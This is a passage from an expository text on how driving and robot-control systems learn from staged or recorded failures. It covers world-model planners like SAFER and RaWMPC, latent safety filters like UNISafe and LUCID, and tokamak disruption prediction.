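In a simulator, the warehouse robot can drive off the dock repeatedly without hurting anyone. Each fall provides training data about what happens past the edge, which safe deliveries and human labels cannot provide. The largest experiments of this kind involve simulated collisions of self-driving cars. The usefulness of these experiments for an agent that must never fail depends on which failures the engineers stage and whether what the model learns holds outside the simulator.

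### Asking a model about a drive that never happened

Engineers might try to avoid staging failures by having a world model predict, from a recording of a safe drive, what would have happened if the driver had acted differently. Zhang and colleagues tested two driving models, Vista and DrivingWorld, on such predictions. They took the correct outcomes from CARLA, a driving simulator that can replay the same traffic while the car drives differently.

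One experiment used 186 cases, each built around an event such as a vehicle emerging from a side street. Each case included a recording of the original drive, a replay in which the car accelerated, slowed down or stopped, and a version of that changed drive without the event. Each model received the video from before the drives diverged, along with the changed path, and generated the next second. A score of 1 meant that the generated video matched the replay with the event, and 0 that it matched the version without it. Vista scored 0.38 overall and DrivingWorld 0.31, so their videos were closer to the version without the event.

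The models missed the event because they didn't use the rest of the original recording, in which the other vehicle appears. When Zhang and colleagues copied that evidence into the new camera view and had the same models fill in the rest, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. This helps analyse past drives, but a planner choosing its next action has no later recording to copy from. The other vehicles in these tests also followed fixed scripts, so the results don't show how real drivers would react to a dangerous manoeuvre.

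Another problem is that data from good driving contains few failures for a model to learn from. *AD-R1* (2025) describes driving models that predict safe outcomes for unsafe plans and therefore reward those plans, and it trains a model on synthesized failures to correct this. Ordinary tests of prediction may not reveal the error because, according to *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Counter-factual Safety in Automated Driving*, they don't directly test whether a model can judge the safety of an action the car never took. The paper instead proposes a benchmark that records the short-term safety outcomes of a planner's candidate manoeuvres in MetaDrive, another driving simulator.

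### More than 30,000 staged collisions

SAFER, which Qu and colleagues built, learns from the failures of other driving agents in simulation. Its expert is a reinforcement-learning agent trained for 11.8 million steps in the CARLA simulator. Thirteen weaker agents are versions of a similar agent saved after 0.2 to 4 million steps, so their mistakes range from a beginner's to a fairly competent driver's. Random disturbances to the steering and acceleration make these weaker agents drive worse for a few seconds at a time.

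The expert also drives with such disturbances and with two scripted mistakes. In one, it keeps the brake on for 3 to 8 seconds when it should move off, for example after a light turns green. In the other, it holds the throttle for 0.5 to 1 second when it should brake for a hazard. Each drive ends at the first collision, red-light violation or stop-sign violation, or when the car gets stuck or leaves its lane. At ten steps per second, the first version of the data set contains about 613 hours of driving:

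| Driver | Hours | Collisions | Average time between collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 278 | 1,669 | 10 minutes |
| Thirteen weaker drivers, with disturbances | 279 | 28,629 | 35 seconds |
| Expert, with disturbances and scripted mistakes | 56 | 268 | 12 minutes |

The weaker drivers caused 94% of the collisions. The scripted mistakes caused few because the program let the expert brake late only when it could still stop before the hazard. Even without any interference, the expert collided about every ten minutes.

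At every step, whoever is driving, the data set records the action the expert would take and the expert's estimate of the future reward from that state. The world model learns from the actual outcome what each mistake leads to, and a separate part of the system learns from the expert's action how to recover. The expert's estimate matters because a weak driver may crash from a position that a good driver could easily handle. If the model learned the value of that position from the weak driver's reward, it would be too pessimistic.

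SAFER doesn't have to cause these failures itself, but other drivers do. The expert and the weaker drivers all learned to drive by trial and error in the simulator.

### What a predicted collision costs

SAFER sees an overhead map drawn from the simulator's internal data, not camera images. Its world model takes the last 1.6 seconds of observations and actions and predicts the next 1.6 seconds in 16 steps. An additional network, the risk head, estimates the probability pₖ that a collision will have happened by step k. The planner scores each plan as

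J = predicted return − 50 × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₆)/16

where the predicted return includes the expert's estimated value at the end of the plan. A collision that is certain from the first step costs 50 points, about as much as a good plan earns in total. If it is certain only at the last step, it costs 50/16, or about 3 points. The charge therefore grows as a collision gets closer, but a large enough predicted return can still outweigh it, as with MOPO's penalty.

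The short horizon would be a problem on the icy dock. A robot sliding towards the edge at 2 metres per second from 3 metres away takes about 2 seconds to reach it with the brakes on. A risk head that predicts only 1.6 seconds ahead would not predict the fall, even though it is already inevitable. Only the expert's estimated value could reflect a fall that far ahead, and only if the expert had learned about ice.

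Drivers brake hard when they are in danger, so a network trained on recorded driving can learn that braking makes collisions more likely. To counter this, Qu and colleagues make a copy of each recorded action sequence with harder braking during training, and penalize the risk head if it predicts a higher risk for the copy than for the original.

This constraint discourages the error but doesn't rule it out. Its assumption can also be wrong, because sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Qu and colleagues turned the constraint off while the system learned from its own driving in MetaDrive, where the other cars replay recorded paths and don't react.

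### How SAFER drove

The main test used 76 routes in CARLA, each driven three times. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor for violations, which falls by 40% with each vehicle collision and by half with each pedestrian collision. The researchers added the parts of SAFER one at a time:

| Version | Driving score | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | Routes completed without a collision |
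|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert's recorded actions | 0.65 | 27.9 | 19.5 | 38.6% |
| Planning without a charge for risk | 0.62 | 31.7 | 20.6 | 38.2% |
| Planning with the charge | 0.70 | 28.3 | 12.7 | 50.4% |
| After 28 hours of its own practice | 0.77 | 20.6 | 8.8 | 57.5% |
| After retraining with more pedestrian encounters | 0.80 | 16.0 | 5.5 | 61.8% |

Planning with the world model was safer than imitation only once the planner was penalized for predicted collisions. The penalty mainly reduced collisions with pedestrians. In the practice stage, SAFER drove in the simulator and learned from the results, including its own collisions. Practice helped only when the researchers updated the risk and reward predictions along with the motion predictions. When they updated only the motion predictions, pedestrian collisions did not fall (14.7 per 100 km, against 12.7 before).

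Staged failures clearly made collisions less frequent but did not come close to eliminating them. Even the final version had 22 collisions per 100 km, or about one every 4.5 km, counting those with fixed objects. That rate comes from dense simulated traffic, so it is not an estimate for real roads.

Qu and colleagues also trained four existing learning methods on the same data, without the expert's labels. DreamerV3 scored 0.82, not significantly different from SAFER's 0.80, and hit pedestrians only 1.1 times per 100 km. The other three scored between 0.43 and 0.73. The expert's labels and SAFER's planner therefore aren't necessary for a good result, although all four methods used the expert's network to process the overhead map.

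None of these comparisons removes the staged failures, so the CARLA experiment doesn't measure how much they contributed. The best evidence is in the last row of the table. Only 2,896 of the 21,287 recorded collisions analysed involved a pedestrian. The researchers added 6.5 million steps of driving, 2.5 million of them with scripted pedestrians stepping into the expert's path, and retrained the system. Pedestrian collisions fell by more than a third. But vehicle collisions also fell, and the car got stuck in 11.0% of drives, up from 6.6%, so some of the improvement may come from having more data in general or from greater caution.

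The results in MetaDrive were more mixed. In 100 test scenarios, another car took a path chosen to cause a collision. SAFER crashed in 31.4% of its drives and DreamerV3 in 44.3%. CurricuVLM, an earlier system trained on dangerous scenarios generated as it learned, crashed in 25.1%. However, SAFER drove slightly faster than CurricuVLM and completed a little more of each route.

### Collisions that the risk head missed

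Qu and colleagues tested the risk head on recordings from the model's training data, so the results show what the model had learned rather than how it handles new situations. They replayed 450 collisions, giving the model the actions that the driver took. From one second before impact, it predicted a collision with a probability above 0.5 in at least 95% of cases. It raised no false alarms in 4,500 checks of collision-free driving.

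The researchers then examined 68 collisions that the final system had during its own test drives. The risk head rarely gave a clear warning beforehand. Its predicted probability rose above 0.5 in the last 1.6 seconds before impact in only 4% of the vehicle collisions and 5% of the pedestrian ones.

The planner's choices explain at least part of the difference. The planner avoids plans with a high predicted risk, so the collisions that still happen are mostly those that the risk head failed to predict. The head did prevent some harm. At 315 moments it flagged the action that imitation alone would have suggested, and in 92% of these cases no collision occurred in the next three seconds. But because of the optimizer's curse, a low predicted risk for the chosen plan is weak evidence that the plan is safe.

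### Dangers missing from the staged failures

The researchers found a gap in pedestrian encounters and partly filled it. The way they staged the failures left other gaps. The late-braking script excluded cases where the expert could no longer stop, so examples of those had to come from the weaker drivers' mistakes.

The overhead map shows the exact positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, so SAFER never encountered a blinded camera or a pedestrian its sensors had missed. The map doesn't show how slippery the road is, so the model could infer this only from how the car had just responded to its controls. For a robot that drives from dry concrete onto ice, that inference may come too late.

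Every drive in the CARLA data also ends at the first collision, so the model learns that a collision happens but not what follows from it. The reward for the final step falls by 1 plus the car's speed in metres per second. At 10 metres per second, hitting a pedestrian lowers the reward by 11 points, and so does running a red light. The planner's extra penalty applies only to collisions, but it is also the same for a pedestrian as for a parked car. The staged failures give the model part of the consequence, but the designers still set how bad it is with a formula.

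### A world model that seeks out its own accidents

Sun, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control for Generalizable End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, do without an expert. Their system, RaWMPC, learns by deliberately driving dangerously in a simulator. Before each short stretch of driving, it does the following:

1. It generates 50 random sequences of ten actions.
2. The world model predicts the result of each one and gives it a cost. Progress lowers the cost, while predicted violations raise it, with a weight of 10 for leaving the lane, 15 for ignoring a traffic sign and 30 for a collision.
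3. The program carries out one of the sequences. At first it picks at random. By the end of training, it picks from the five with the highest cost 30% of the time, and otherwise from the five with the lowest.
4. The world model learns from what happens.

The program uses the model's current predictions to pick high-penalty sequences, so it deliberately visits only the dangers that the model already predicts. Picking low-penalty sequences can reveal the others. If the model wrongly predicted that the floor continued past the edge of the dock, the shortcut would have a low predicted penalty, the simulated robot would drive off, and the model would learn from the fall. Planners tend to favour sequences that their world model wrongly rates as good, which is useful as long as the accidents are harmless.

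This study includes the comparison that SAFER's lacks. RaWMPC completed 70.5% of the 220 short CARLA routes in the Bench2Drive test. Without the deliberately dangerous driving, but with the random and low-cost driving kept, the figure fell to 61.7%. With random driving alone, it was 46.8%.

Safe recordings were a poor substitute for dangerous experience. Sun and colleagues kept the total amount of training data fixed and varied the share that came from recordings without violations. The driving score was 87.3 with no such recordings, 88.3 with 10% and 87.0 with 30%. They think the score fell at 30% because the safe recordings replaced dangerous experience. When the model trained on safe recordings, the correct answer for every kind of violation was "no", so it could learn how traffic moves but not what a violation looks like.

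After training, the model predicted 99% of pedestrian collisions, but only 52% of its warnings about them were correct. It missed 16% of collisions with vehicles. Planning ten steps ahead worked much better than planning five, but with fifteen steps the success rate dropped to 62.4%, probably because errors accumulate in longer predictions.

SAFER and RaWMPC were evaluated on different tests with different inputs, so their scores don't show which approach is better. SAFER relies on an expert to supply the action a driver should have taken before a crash, whereas RaWMPC selects actions by comparing their predicted outcomes. When Sun and colleagues trained the part of RaWMPC that proposes actions on an expert's choices, the success rate was 68.3%, slightly below the 70.5% it reached with the world model's evaluations. Together with DreamerV3's result, this suggests that a world model can make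 good use of failures without an expert supplying the right action, though it still needs a setting where failures can happen.

### Practice in one environment, caution in another

Researchers proposed in 2019 and 2020 that an agent should learn about danger where failures do little harm, then act carefully where they could be serious. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) called their version CARL in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*. A CARL agent first practises in varied environments, such as simulators with different settings. It learns a model that predicts what will happen, including which states are catastrophic, and how uncertain those predictions are. In a new environment, it avoids plans that could lead to a catastrophic state and keeps updating the model.

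CARL had fewer failures and higher rewards than other adaptation methods in simulated driving, pole balancing, running and object handling. With CARL, the warehouse robot would practise on many simulated docks with different floors and loads. It would learn there that edges are dangerous and that floors vary, so at the real dock it would only have to learn how that particular floor behaves.

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) transferred only an estimate of risk from one task to another. The agent practised one task and trained a safety critic to estimate the risk of later failure. When the agent learned a new task, the critic ruled out actions whose estimated risk was too high. In simulated navigation, walking and object handling, the agent had substantially fewer accidents, such as falls and dropped objects. Unlike CARL's model, the critic doesn't predict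 what a failure would look like.

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent trained in only a few environments can perform perfectly in them and still fail dangerously in new ones. In a simple grid world, they greatly reduced the number of catastrophes by averaging several networks and adding a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Similar measures made no significant difference in the more varied video game CoinRun, but the networks' uncertainty helped predict a catastrophe a few steps ahead, early enough to ask a person for help.

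These are old results on small tasks, but current systems have the same weakness. Practice raised SAFER's driving score by 0.07 on routes in the four towns where it had practised, but did not improve the score in two towns that contributed no training data.

Sun and colleagues tested RaWMPC in simulated rain. It successfully completed 15.0% of the rainy routes when trained in both sun and rain, and 10.8% when trained only in sun. The success rate of SimLingo, the strongest competing system in that test, dropped more, from 13.7% to 9.0%. All of these rates are low, so RaWMPC's smaller drop doesn't mean that it drove safely in the rain.

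### From the simulator to a real machine

A real dock differs from every simulated one. Engineers usually prepare for this with domain randomization, which means varying the simulator's settings, such as friction and weight, so that the agent has to cope with all of them. This doesn't by itself make the agent safe, because standard training maximizes the average reward over the variants, which can be high even if the agent fails badly in a few.

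Suppose the robot can brake late, which earns one extra point, or early, which is safe on every floor. Late braking causes a fall on greasy floors, which are 5% of the simulated floors, and each fall deducts 10 points. On average, late braking gains 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. The trained robot therefore brakes late and falls on every greasy floor, while a pessimistic agent would brake early.

Planning for the worst case is hard to do at scale, so As, Qu and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler form of pessimism in *SPiDR*. Their method adds a penalty to the safety cost based on how much the randomized simulators disagree about the next state. The agent must then keep this higher cost within its safety limit. If the penalty is large enough to cover the difference between simulator and reality, the real cost also stays within the limit. In tests on two kinds of real robot, the method kept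 the robots within their safety limits while they still performed well. Like ActSafe, SPiDR limits only the expected cost.

SOOPER takes only its cautious fallback policy from the simulator, but that policy must then remain safe on the real machine.

Randomization and pessimism cover only the differences that the engineers thought to vary. They can fail on others, just as a shield designed for wet floors can fail on spilled oil.

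A hazard that is missing from the simulator altogether is worse. If every simulated warehouse has floor where the real one has a drop, varying the friction will never produce a fall over the edge. The simulators will predict nearly the same outcome there, so SPiDR's penalty for disagreement between them will be close to zero.

Neither SAFER nor RaWMPC has yet driven a real car. RaWMPC had the best score among the learning systems compared on NAVSIM (91.3, against 94.8 for human drivers), which evaluates four-second plans on recorded real-world scenes. But the other road users in these scenes don't react to the plan. Sun and colleagues leave the transfer to real vehicles for future work.

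Qu and colleagues suggest using a proving ground, where a safety driver could let the car make recoverable mistakes and an expert could label them. This would replace the simulator's assumptions about grip and sensors with measurements. For the warehouse robot, a marked line in an open yard could stand in for the edge. The robot could safely overshoot the line on wet and dry ground and learn how early to brake, but it would still have no record of a fall.

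## Robot experiments on what world models predict outside their data

When a planner evaluates a route over an edge, the robot's world model predicts what happens past the edge, even if the robot has never fallen. Since 2025, researchers have used real robot arms to test how reliable such predictions are and whether a robot can detect the unreliable ones. Most of these experiments use a safety filter. Like a shield, the filter replaces dangerous actions, but it learns what is dangerous from labelled images instead of a written rule.

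### Latent safety filters

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, wanted a robot arm to avoid failures that are hard to define in a formula, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. Their latent safety filter combines a world model, a classifier and a safety value. The world model's internal state, called the latent state z, is a long list of numbers computed from camera images, and z′ is the next latent state that the model predicts for an action. The classifier ℓ(z) learns from labelled images to output a positive number for a safe state and a negative one for a visible failure. The safety value V(z) estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure:

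V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of E[V(z′)] }

E stands for the average over the world model's predictions. The value of a state is the lower of how safe the state looks now and the value of the best next state the robot can reach. Applied repeatedly, the formula gives the safety level at the worst moment of the robot's best attempt to avoid failure. Because the formula takes a minimum instead of a sum, later successes cannot make up for a failure.

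Suppose ℓ is 1 on the dock and −1 past the edge. The warehouse robot is sliding towards the edge on ice at 2 metres per second and needs about 4 metres to stop. At 5 metres from the edge, it can still brake in time, so V is 1. At 3 metres, ℓ is still 1, but every action ends in a fall, so V is −1. The filter can find where a fall becomes unavoidable even though people labelled only the fall itself. But if the world model predicts floor past the edge, V is 1 everywhere.

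Nobody can compute V exactly for a latent state with hundreds of numbers, so Nakamura and colleagues estimate it by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts. This also produces a safety policy that steers away from failure as well as it can. While the robot works, the filter predicts the next latent state z′ for each action that a person or the robot's usual policy proposes. The robot carries out the action if V(z′) is above a small margin; otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

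### 150 deliberate spills

Nakamura and colleagues trained the filter for the bag of sweets on 1,300 attempts recorded on the real arm. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 an operator picked up the bag without spilling anything, and in 150 the operator spilled sweets on the table. The researchers labelled the visible spills by hand.

They then tested the filter on a policy that lifted the bag by its closed end. This policy had learned from demonstrations with a bag whose opening was sealed on the inside. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. A better policy lost only one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not worsen its performance.

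The filter also worked on bags of the same sweets in other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from some bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the image encoder represented the new bags as similar to the old ones, but that the model of how bags move did not apply to them. They also say that the filter can protect only against outcomes that its world model can predict, so the model needs some unsafe data. Collecting 150 unsafe examples would cost far more if each one meant driving a robot off a dock instead of spilling sweets.

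Gaps in the training data can make a safety filter too cautious. In a simulated driving task, Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on a car that only went straight or turned left. The filter then classified a state as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right, because the model had data on collisions but none on right turns. When the data lacks collisions, the filter is too permissive instead.

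### Imagined escapes from danger

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested this second case. A simulated car, seen from above, had to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but the training data contained no drives into the rectangle. When the world model predicted such a drive, its images showed the car jumping out of the rectangle to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction overestimates how safe the drive is.

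The researchers call this a hallucination, which they say happens because generative world models tend to produce familiar scenes even from unfamiliar inputs. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in simulated walking and balancing tasks. Imagined rollouts that began in unfamiliar states drifted back towards familiar ones, and the disagreement within an ensemble fell as they did, although the predicted motion was still far from the true motion. A model trained in the warehouse's aisles might likewise turn the space beyond the dock into another aisle.

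Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar is therefore a poor test. Seo and colleagues instead check the combination of current state and action that leads to it. In a car task whose training data contained no failures, the filter classified 44% of unsafe states as safe with a check on the predicted state alone, and 5% with the check on the current state and action.

### Treating an unfamiliar step as a failure

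Their filter, UNISafe, measures unfamiliarity with an ensemble of five or ten small networks. Each network predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state, and the uncertainty u is

u = spread of the combined prediction − average spread of the separate predictions

where "spread" is a form of entropy. If a block might really fall either way and all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and u is zero. If each network confidently predicts a different outcome, u is large. The filter replaces the classifier's output with

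min{ ℓ(z), κ × (ε − u) }

where ε is a threshold and κ a positive constant. This is negative if the state looks like a failure or if u exceeds ε, so the filter steers away from both. MOReL's HALT state applies the same pessimism, but UNISafe also learns a policy for getting back to familiar states.

The researchers set the threshold ε by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses recordings kept out of training. In one task, they had 100 such recordings. For each one, they found the level that u stayed below in 95% of steps, then sorted the 100 levels from lowest to highest and used the 96th as ε. For a new recording from the same source, there is then at least a 95% chance that u exceeds ε in no more than 5% of steps. This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but doesn't limit missed dangers, because the calibration recordings contain no unfamiliar steps.

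Experiments are therefore needed to measure how well the filter catches dangers missing from the training data. In the car task without failures, the researchers trained the world model on 1,000 drives that never entered the forbidden area. UNISafe correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones, and its safety policy kept the car safe in about 97% of test drives.

In another test, they started with 1,000 expert drives that avoided a circular obstacle and added random drives, some of which hit it. Each score below averages the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states that the filter classified correctly, so a filter that labels every state safe scores 0.50.

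| Random drives added | Share of data showing a failure | Ordinary latent safety filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 6.7% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

When the data contained no failures, the ordinary filter was useless, while UNISafe was fairly accurate. Adding ten random drives to the data closed more than half of UNISafe's remaining gap to a perfect score. With 500 random drives, the check for unfamiliar steps no longer made a difference.

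The test with the circle suited this approach because a program that knew the true safety boundary had generated the expert drives. The program acted randomly until it reached the boundary and only then switched to safe actions, so the data ended almost exactly where the danger began. The warehouse robot's data, by contrast, end two metres before the edge. The area outside the car's map was also unfamiliar but harmless, and the researchers used the car's true position to switch off the penalty there. A robot facing a newly opened aisle would likewise need someone to tell it that the aisle is harmless.

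### Fewer failures and more unfinished tasks

Seo and colleagues next had a simulated robot arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. They trained the filters on 3,000 recordings that included failures, except for one filter that learned from 1,500 successes and treated everything else as unfamiliar. They applied each filter to a policy trained by reinforcement learning and to one trained by imitation:

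| Policy | Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| | Ordinary latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| | Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Imitation | None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| | Ordinary latent safety filter | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| | Trained on successes only | 50% | 38% | 12% |
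| | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |

With the imitation policy, UNISafe cut the failure rate by 29 percentage points but raised the success rate by only 5. The other 24 points became unfinished attempts. UNISafe overrode about 38% of each policy's actions. Replacing failures with unfinished attempts is worthwhile when a failure would be a catastrophe, but a filter that still allows failure in 15% of attempts is far from sufficient.

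A policy trained with a gradual penalty for uncertainty, like MOPO's, failed in 63% of attempts, and in 95% when the researchers varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. Adding UNISafe to the same policy reduced these failure rates to 26% and 36%.

In the test on a real arm, the robot had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data consisted of 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure. The researchers then replayed the actions from 50 recordings in which the tower had collapsed and let each filter intervene. The tower collapsed in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the ordinary filter.

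This is strong evidence that the check for unfamiliar steps helps on a real robot when the data contain few failures. But the model had 90 failures to learn from, so the experiment doesn't test a model that has had none. It also doesn't show how often the robot could have finished the task after an intervention, because replayed actions can't adapt.

If even the safety policy's action would lead to an unfamiliar step, UNISafe halts the robot so that a person can take over. Like Liaw and Plaut's option to do nothing, this helps only where stopping is safe. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state, and they warn that a prediction can be wrong even where the ensemble agrees.

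### Filters built from safe data alone

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, do without failures altogether. Their method needs only safe demonstrations and makes its own stand-ins for danger:

1. A network learns how likely the demonstrators are to take each action in each state.
2. The program samples other actions in the demonstrated states and keeps those that the demonstrators would be very unlikely to take.
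3. A learned model of the dynamics predicts where each of these actions would lead after one step, and the program labels the result unsafe.
4. A second network learns a function that is positive in demonstrated states and negative in the stand-ins. As with a barrier certificate, the training also discourages the function from falling too quickly along demonstrated actions.

The filter then changes a proposed action as little as possible while keeping the function from falling too fast. In two simulated control tasks with camera images, it kept the system closer to the demonstrated states and made it much safer. Training encourages the required properties but doesn't guarantee that they hold everywhere. The demonstrations must also exclude states from which failure is already inevitable.

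This method would probably keep the warehouse robot away from the edge. No demonstrator drives forward at the two-metre mark, so the program would label the next stretch of floor unsafe without any information about the drop. Like the pessimistic agent, it would also keep the robot out of the unopened aisle.

In the block-pulling experiment, the filter trained only on successes did slightly better than the ordinary filter that had learned from failures. But with the more varied blocks, the success-only filter reduced the reinforcement-learning policy's failure rate only from 52% to 46%, while UNISafe reduced it to 22%. Seo and colleagues conclude that successes alone are not enough in complex settings. However, the success-only filter also had half as many recordings, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the missing failures.

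Some of a safety filter's refusals of safe actions come from the latent state itself. If the encoder gives a safe situation and a dangerous one nearly the same latent state, a filter can't refuse one and allow the other. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, sort recorded steps into cells with similar latent states and actions. They then measure the "overlap", which is the share of safe steps whose cell also contains an unsafe step. If 150 of 1,000 safe steps share a cell with an unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse every unsafe step only by also refusing at least 15% of the safe ones.

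In a visual navigation task, Mootz and colleagues got the lowest overlap with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. At the same calibrated limit on missed dangers, the filter using this encoder also blocked the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. But the encoder learns from examples of unsafe steps. If the record contains no unsafe steps, the overlap is zero for every encoder, even one that leaves out the edge of the dock.

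### Evidence that comes after a surprise

An ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a simulated car's world model on 1,500 drives that did not include a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as usual. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the region than outside it, and the car crashed under UNISafe. In a more complicated simulated task with a robot arm, the disagreement exceeded the threshold so often that the robot stalled.

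Cao and Bansal use the world model's observed errors instead. After each step, the filter compares the latent state that the model predicted with the one that the encoder computes from the new camera image. The distance between the two is the prediction error. The filter then draws a ball around its next prediction and uses the lowest safety value inside the ball:

lowest V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

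where ẑ is the predicted latent state and q is the radius. The radius starts at a maximum that the researchers calibrate beforehand. Later it follows a percentile of the errors so far, starting from the 80th. With their settings, each error larger than the radius raises the percentile by four points, and each smaller one lowers it by one point. The filter thus becomes more cautious after surprises and less cautious while the predictions are accurate.

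In the slippery region, the error rose sharply as soon as the car sped up, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle. The researchers then tested the method on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The training data contained 350 successes and 150 failures. In 480 runs, they replayed successful and failed throws under four filters. When they fed the world model camera images delayed by ten frames, about two thirds of a second, the new method prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other three. When they jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, both the new method and UNISafe prevented many failures.

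The filter can measure an error only after the robot has acted. That was soon enough for the car, because it entered the slippery region before it reached the obstacle. On the icy dock, whether the filter measures the error soon enough depends on when the robot first brakes. A robot that rolls onto ice at a steady speed may move just as its model predicts, so the error stays small until it tries to slow down. If it first brakes one metre from the edge, as it safely could on dry concrete, it discovers the ice three metres too late. Briefly testing the brakes five metres from the edge would reveal the ice in time.

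The drop gives no such warning, because the first large prediction error comes with the fall. A long run of accurate predictions also shrinks the radius, so the filter would be less conservative at the edge than when it started. A larger radius might not help either, because the filter uses the lowest safety value near the prediction, and a value function derived from a model without falls may have no low values there.

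Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius, assuming that new runs resemble the calibration runs. With the settings from the tomato test, the limit is up to 45% of steps in a long run, and it holds with a probability of at least 75%. The actual rate may be much lower, but the error could still exceed the radius at a step where this would lead to a failure. The researchers describe their method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees.

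### Looking for the worst outcome before acting

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) presents LUCID, a method that prepares for surprises in advance. It trains an adversary to alter the world model's predictions so that the outcome is as unsafe as possible, and it trains a safety policy to cope with those altered predictions. Calibrated limits keep the altered predictions close to the original ones and within the range of familiar states.

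A real robot arm had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without dropping or flipping it. The researchers put different kinds of tape on the spatula to change its friction, which the robot could not observe directly. After training on 900 recordings with every failure labelled, LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

The limits on the adversary were essential. In a simulated task where a robot had to tip one block off another, adding the LUCID filter raised the policy's success rate from 44% to 73% and lowered its failure rate from 54% to 19%. When the researchers removed the requirement that altered predictions stay familiar, the adversary produced physically impossible accidents for almost any action. The robot never completed the task and still failed in 43% of attempts.

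LUCID, too, can find only dangers that the world model has learned to represent. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge this limit and call for training data that include failures, rare outcomes and varied physical conditions.

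## Records of accidents that others have suffered

Some failure data already exist from accidents that other machines and people have had. Physicists have recorded the collapse of hundreds of fusion plasmas, dashcams have filmed collisions, and hospital staff have written up injuries. A new system can learn from these records without having an accident itself, but its engineers must assume that its hazards resemble the recorded ones. Fusion researchers have tested this assumption most directly, by training a program on one machine's accidents and trying it on another.

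### Why large fusion machines can afford few failures

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. Physicists hope to use tokamaks to generate power from nuclear fusion. In each pulse, they drive an electric current through the plasma, hold it steady and then bring it down. In a disruption, confinement suddenly fails. The core loses its heat and then the current collapses, which puts extreme thermal and electromagnetic loads on the machine.

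Researchers often tolerate disruptions in existing tokamaks as a by-product of exploring operating limits. They can't do so at ITER, the much larger international tokamak under construction in France, because disruptions there could damage its structure. *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation* (Liu, Xue et al., 2026) cites a limit of 1% on ITER's disruption rate at full power. Like the warehouse robot, ITER will start with no data of its own, and if its operators succeed, it will never collect many examples of disruptions.

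A good record at low power is also a poor guide to performance at higher power. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) cites a recent campaign at JET, a large European tokamak. When operators raised the plasma current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes, the share of pulses that disrupted rose from about 20% to about 50%.

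### Training on one tokamak and testing on another

A disruption predictor is simpler than a world model. It takes recent sensor readings and outputs a warning, but it doesn't predict what would follow from a different action. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict disruptions on many tokamaks. *Hierarchical Multi-to-Single-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Disruption Prediction in EAST* (2026) cites work on machines in Europe, Japan, China and the United States, including an early deep-learning predictor that Kates-Harbeck and colleagues published in 2019.

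These predictors usually get much worse when researchers move them to a new machine. Liu and colleagues give two reasons. The sensors differ in type, position and noise, so the same plasma produces different readings. The physics can differ too, because a machine like ITER will have causes of disruption that older machines never had.

Several groups have tried to predict disruptions using little data from the new machine. One used the relationship between a machine's low-performance and high-performance pulses, so that engineers could collect data at low performance first. Another chose input features on physical grounds, which reduced the number of pulses needed from the new machine. A third treated disruptions as anomalies and retrained its detector continually from the first pulse onward. A study of data from several machines found that stable plasmas look different on each machine, while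 the changes that lead up to a disruption follow common patterns. If that holds generally, a transferred predictor should detect many real disruptions but also raise many false alarms, because the new machine's stable plasmas differ from those in its training data.

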